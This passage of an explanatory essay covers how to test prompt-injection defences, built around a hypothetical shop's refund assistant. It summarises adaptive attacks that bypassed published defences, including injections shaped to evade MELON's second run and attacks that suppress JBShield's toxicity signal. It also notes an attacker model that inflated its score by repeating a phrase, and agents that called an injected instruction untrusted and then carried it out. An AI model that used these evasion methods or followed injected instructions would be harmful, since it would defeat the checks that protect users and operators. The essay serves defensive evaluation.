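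Cisco's labels also add uncertainty, because the report uses outcomes already recorded in the company's dataset without rechecking them and gives no error rate for the judges. The prompts are deliberately difficult, and many seek harmful content such as hate speech, so the rates would not predict how often a gift message could trigger a refund.

Cisco sells security software for AI applications. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* quotes the company's conclusion that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", with guardrails and monitoring while the model runs. The advice is reasonable, but Cisco tested the models without such guardrails, so its results do not measure how much those products would help.

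### What a result must state

A success rate is useful to another team only if they know how the tester obtained it. For an attack on the shop's assistant, a complete result might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | The model's file hash, the date of the system prompt and the version of the refund gateway |
| Configuration | Reasoning on, a limit of 4,096 tokens, and the injection detector at its default threshold |
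| Attacker's access | Two ordinary accounts, and gift messages of up to 200 characters |
| Attempts | 20 scenarios with 15 attempts each, revised after every failure |
| Successes | 9 of 300 attempts (3%), in 2 of 20 scenarios (10%), with the counts for each scenario |
| Judge | Payment records for refunds, and a person who read every reply for leaked addresses |
| Severity | Refunds of up to £100, which the shop may be able to recover |
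| Legitimate tasks | 188 of 200 completed with the defences on, and 191 with them off |

Severity needs its own row because a success rate counts every success equally. If an attack on the assistant produces eight small refunds and one leaked address, the shop should see the leak separately. *CounterSteer* likewise keeps attacks that make an agent call the wrong tool separate from attacks that change the details of a legitimate call, because its defence affects the two differently.

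*CounterSteer* reports the number of legitimate tasks completed as a percentage of the number the same model completes with no defence and no attack. That baseline was low for Llama 3.1 8B, which completed only 13 to 15 of 56 ordinary tasks in those tests. An agent that rarely finishes its own tasks may also be unable to finish the attacker's, so a low attack success rate for such an agent is poor evidence that a defence works.

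## Why passing a checklist does not show that a system resists attack

The shop's testers collect 279 known prompt injections and put each one in a gift message. None of them produces an improper refund. The testers have learned that those 279 messages failed against this version of the assistant. To conclude that the assistant resists prompt injection, they would also have to assume that attackers will send messages like the ones on the list.

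An attacker can study an application's defences, see which messages fail and write different ones, so passing a checklist does not show that the application will resist attack. By contrast, a factory can drop 279 kettles and estimate how many will break in customers' kitchens, because a kitchen floor does not change in response to the test.

### Known attacks and chosen attacks

Suppose one in 10,000 possible gift messages works as an attack. A random set of 279 messages has about a 97% chance of containing none of the working ones. But an attacker can learn from his failures instead of writing messages at random. If a working message needs the right opening, pretext, claimed sender and format, with ten options for each, there are 10,000 combinations. Someone who could tell when each choice was right would need at most 40 attempts. An attacker learns less than that from real replies, so he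 would need more than 40 attempts, but probably far fewer than 10,000.

A checklist measures the average chance of success over the attacks on the list, but the shop's security depends on the highest chance of success among all the attacks that someone could find.

If one attack on a checklist succeeds, the system is vulnerable, but a clean result does not prove that the system resists attack. Checklists are still worth running because they take little effort and catch old faults that return after an update. A clean result is also strong evidence where ordinary software enforces the rule being tested, such as the limit on automatic refunds.

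### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is one designed or revised in response to a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations used such attacks on 12 published defences in an October 2025 study, which is in the USENIX Security 2026 programme. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

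Every attack in the study followed the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score them by running them against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method of writing attacks, using what the scores revealed.

Four families of attack carried out these steps in different ways. The gradient method used the model's weights to choose which tokens to replace. In the reinforcement-learning method, an attacker model had five tries in each of 32 sessions per case, and training then adjusted its weights. This model also received the part of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works. In the search method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and a critic model rated the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per case. In the human method, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the agent's reasoning and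 tool calls.

| Type | Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an instruction that software has tuned to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to cut off harmful answers | 100% |
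| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Does the same for agents | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 90% or more |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret after reading the text | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
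| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These rates come from different benchmarks and attacks, so they cannot be used to rank the defences, and comparing them with the rates for fixed attacks is more informative. AgentDojo's own attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2%. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because the automated scores were sometimes wrong. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times.

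The attack on MELON shows how knowledge of a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the data, so MELON raises an alarm. Once the search software had a description of this design, it generated injections that asked for the harmful action only when the task was not a summary, so the harmful call did not appear in the second run and there was no match to trigger the alarm.

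The benchmark's standard attack template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence. A tester who used only that template would have given the model a perfect score, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases with no added defence and in 47% to 81% with one. The search was more successful against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with rates from 71% to 100%.

### People compared with search software

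The competition and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, but many people had tried each scenario and the search had run only once. A fairer comparison is with the three people who attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Even this comparison is rough, because people spent more effort on some scenarios than others.

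Some defences made people's attacks much less likely to succeed. In one office scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it. If each attempt had an independent 0.4% chance, an attacker would still have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 173 attempts. In another scenario, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 28.8% without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Different people may have attempted the two versions, so spotlighting did not necessarily cause the difference.

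### Studying the defence

Earlier and later studies found the same weakness. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bypassed all eight defences it tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker model that could only query the defended system and read its output, and found leading defences vulnerable across 13 benchmarks. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), template attacks almost never worked on a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, but a trained attacker got through with injections unlike those in the defence's training data.

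An attacker need not be an expert to study a defence. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, AI coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of the defences Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, found hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks to exploit them. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. Keeping the code secret would prevent this kind of analysis, but the search attack on MELON often worked without any knowledge of MELON's design.

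A defence can also fail after its own developers have tested it adaptively. JBShield checks a model's internal state for two signals, one that a request is toxic and one that it is a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if both are strong. Its developers tried attacks that weakened the first signal while strengthening the second, and reported a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) developed three versions of an attack, the last of which suppressed both the toxic signal and the model's internal tendency to refuse. The jailbreak signal stayed active, but weakening the toxic signal was enough to avoid the alarm. The attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best. Against a version of JBShield that also tries to correct the model's behaviour, it succeeded 30.7% of the time. These attacks require the model's weights, which an attacker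 could have for the shop's open model but normally would not have for a closed one.

### Continuing after the checklist is finished

The list of 279 prompts at the start of this section comes from a library that Jannawar (2026) assembled from hacking competitions, industry tests and research papers for *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington. He ran the library against three test applications. A genetic search needed only three to five generations to defeat targets that had resisted the entire library. Leaked information accounted for only a quarter of the score that guided the search, so a high score alone would not prove harm. Jannawar also built the targets himself. The result is a clear example of the problem, but it cannot show how common it is in commercial applications.

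Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how much an attacker's persistence matters. They hid three secrets in a system prompt and let an attacker model send ten messages per round, learning from the replies. After 25 rounds, most defences had leaked little. The researchers then continued for up to 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round of the first serious leak |
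|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Telling the model to give the system prompt priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |

Leak scores stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped in a single round, so a tester who extrapolated from the first 25 rounds would not have predicted the jump. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and they tested each of these defences on only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off. Their advice to test for longer favours their product, but the round-by-round scores support it.

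### Defences that held up in 2026

Some recent defences have done much better against adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to check before each action whether the text a tool has just returned contains an instruction, and whether the planned action serves the user's request. The second check gives the agent a fixed reference even when an attacker disguises an instruction, because the attacker cannot change the user's request.

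The researchers tested this defence, RETA, with six adaptive attacks on two small models. The most effective attack succeeded in 7.5% of 40 cases on one model and 5% on the other. RETA reduced the average success rate of the six attacks from 32.1% to 2.9% on the first model and from 14.2% to 3.8% on the second. The agents completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out anyway. A tester should therefore judge RETA by the agent's actions, not its written reasoning.

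He and colleagues also used RETA's test set-up to examine seven older defences. On one model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Part of this increase probably comes from the choice of cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable.

PIPETTE, the same team's later method, reduced the success rate of a genetic search from 92.5% to 10% on one model and from 70% to 5% on another. The 10% figure represents 4 successes in 40 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 23%. The model that wrote the attacks was also small, with 4 billion parameters.

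A more important limit is that the searches adapted only to the agent's behaviour. He et al. distinguish "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know the defence, from "iterative-adaptive" attackers, who revise their text after each failure. Their threat model allows the attacker to know how PIPETTE works, but the searches received no instructions about it. An attacker who read the paper might do better, as happened with MELON.

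Derya and Sunar attacked their own replacement for JBShield with full knowledge of its design. The replacement measures the model's tendency to refuse at several layers and several points in the text, and looks for patterns unlike those of ordinary prompts. An attacker therefore has to suppress refusal while keeping the pattern normal, and these aims conflict. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. But JBShield's developers had also reported good results from an adaptive test, so researchers who did not design the replacement need to confirm this result.

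### How a good result expires

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives the clearest evidence that resistance depends on the attacker. In November 2026, the researchers observed that fewer than 1% of the attacks saved from a public human competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and see one another's best attempts. Each agent has 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of 320.

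The test had 100 scenarios. In one, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent record false health readings. The table shows how often four attackers succeeded within the first 150 attempts.

| Attacking model | Success against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Success against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 0% |
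| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% | 13% |

Testing with only the first three attackers would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect record. With all 320 attempts, the strongest attacker succeeded against it in 34% of scenarios. The same attacker succeeded in 99% of scenarios against each of three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The researchers switched off the defences outside the model, so these figures do not describe Google's products as customers use them. Most of the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so a model could not resist them simply by detecting danger. A model might more often resist a request to move money. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals partly because several harmless steps can add up to a harmful one.

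Their results also show why a tester should not treat each scenario in isolation. When the attacker could reuse techniques that worked in earlier scenarios, its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 65% to 95%. At the shop, someone who finds a trick that works in the gift message may well try it in a help-page tip.

### Do real attackers have these resources?

One objection to the adaptive studies is that they give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power, and when they attacked a filter, their search software received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. An attacker who writes gift messages to a shop sees much less, and the shop can close his account.

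The objection is right about how often such attacks will happen, since the studies show only that a determined attacker can find working attacks, not that most attackers will. But finding one often took little effort. When the search attack worked, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. An attacker could also practise on a copy of the shop's open model, without the risk of having his account closed.

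A defence can still be sound if it relies on attacks being expensive, as encryption does. Nasr and colleagues reject defences that can be broken at a cost anyone could pay, such as a day's use of a cluster of graphics processors. The shop can compare the cost of finding an attack with what the attacker could gain before staff notice. Nobody would spend £5,000 on computing to get one £35 refund, but someone might if the same message worked 500 times.

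### What filters are still good for

Another objection is that most attackers copy attacks they find online, and filters stop many of these. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful for this. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard attack template succeeded 30% of the time with no added defence and never with the PIGuard filter.

The filter's benefit can be large. Suppose 1,000 people attack an assistant with those rates, of whom 990 copy the template and 10 adapt their attacks. Without the filter, about 297 copied attacks and all 10 adaptive ones would succeed. With it, only about 7 adaptive attacks would. A company could reasonably install the filter for that reason alone. However, this calculation no longer holds once one of those seven attackers publishes the message that worked and the 990 people who had copied the template copy it instead.

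PIGuard also reduced ordinary performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without it and 39% with it. PromptGuard barely reduced ordinary performance, but the template still succeeded 26% of the time. The case for filters therefore depends on which filter is used, and it covers only common attacks, so it does not show that the system resists attack.

### Why few incidents are weak evidence

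Recorded incidents of prompt injection are also few, as the data behind OWASP's 2026 ranking shows. If the danger were as great as the adaptive studies suggest, one might expect more. The number of recorded incidents can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = attempts × success rate × share that someone detects and records

Only the success rate of attacks measures resistance, and a count of recorded incidents does not reveal that rate. If attackers made 1,000 attempts, half of them worked and people recorded 1% of the successes, the database would contain 5 incidents. It would also contain 5 if attackers made 100,000 attempts, 1 in 10,000 worked and people recorded half of the successes, even though the systems in this second case are far more resistant.

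If victims usually notice their losses, a low count offers some reassurance about losses so far, but it does not show what will happen when more agents can move money and more people have a reason to attack them.

### What a robustness claim must contain

The claim "the assistant resists prompt injection" is too vague to test. A claim that another team could check, and perhaps refute, needs at least five parts.

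| Part | Example for the shop |
|---|---|
| A bounded goal | No gift message produces a refund that the recipient did not request |
| The attacker's access and budget | Two ordinary accounts, messages of up to 200 characters, no view of the model's reasoning, and 320 attempts per scenario |
| Adaptive attempts | Testers read the defence's code and revised their attacks after every failure |
| Independent reproduction | A second team, using its own attacks, reached the same result |
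| Conditions that end the claim | A change to the model, prompt, tools or filters, a stronger published attack, or the passing of six months |

The goal has to be narrow because a model can resist one kind of request and accept another. An agent that refuses to send money to a stranger might still change a delivery address, which could cost the customer as much.

Small differences in access can change the result. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 100 of Kurakin and colleagues' scenarios, but the same attacker succeeded in 8 when it could also read Argon's reasoning. If the shop displays its assistant's reasoning to customers, it cannot rely on a test that kept the reasoning hidden. The number of attempts also matters, as Argon's failures against the strongest attacker rose from 13 after 150 attempts to 34 after 320.

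A report that calls its attacks "adaptive" should state what they were adapted to. JBShield's developers changed their attacks to suit the defence, but chose an objective that did not work. PIPETTE's testers revised their attacks many times, but without using knowledge of its design. A strong test uses knowledge of the defence's design and also revises the attacks repeatedly. Nasr and colleagues suggest that a defence's developers spend time trying to break it by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. They also recommend making it easy for outsiders to try attacking the defence.

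Independent reproduction is currently hard because most developers of strong automated attackers keep them private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that they could reproduce from public code, part of a toolkit called Prompt Siren. It broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Google's usual defences in place. Their own method, limited to 25 attempts, broke 6. The difference of four cases could be chance, but a company that relied on the public tool could not know what a better attacker could do.

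Attack results need reproduction too. *Learning to Inject* reports two success rates, 35% and 40%, from a separate run of the evolutionary search used in the study of 12 defences. Both are well below most of the original rates. The test set-up was different, so they do not contradict the original results, but they show that using a published attack does not guarantee a strong test. A team that runs a published attack and sees few successes should first confirm that it works against an undefended model.

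Finally, the shop should specify when the claim stops being valid. An update to the model is one obvious condition. The shop should also repeat the test when a better attacking model becomes available, which is easier to forget because nothing in the shop's own system has changed.

### Resistance and limits outside the model

A different kind of claim is about what the system can do after an attack succeeds. For example, the shop's refund gateway takes the card from the payment records whatever the model writes, so refunds go to the original card even if the model is fooled by an attack that nobody has invented yet.

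However, the protection covers only that rule and would not stop the gift fraud described earlier. The code can also contain errors, so it still needs testing, but it is ordinary software, in which one fix can remove a fault for good.

Tests of output filtering show how easily people can overstate such a limit. In Deep and colleagues' tests, a program outside the model blocked any reply that contained text from the system prompt, and the researchers counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That would suggest a leak rate below 0.02% by the rule of three, but the scoring program also searched only for exact text. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out one letter at a time, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. The test is therefore good evidence that the filter stops exact copies, but not that the secrets were safe.

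Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt. If the refund service holds its own password and the model never receives it, no injection can make the model reveal it. Designs such as CaMeL apply similar reasoning to an agent's plan. Nasr and colleagues left them out of the study because an injection could not change the plan in most of the chosen scenarios. They suggest testing these designs on tasks where the agent's next step must depend on what it reads.

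Resistance to known attacks reduces routine losses, while limits reduce the loss when someone finds an attack that usually works. Suppose the shop faces 200 attacks a day, each worth £35, and 1% succeed. It loses £70 a day. If someone then finds an attack that works 90% of the time, the daily loss rises to £6,300, and the earlier test results are no help. A daily limit of £500 on automatic refunds would cap the loss at £500 whatever the success rate, but on busy days honest customers would also have to wait for staff to approve their refunds.
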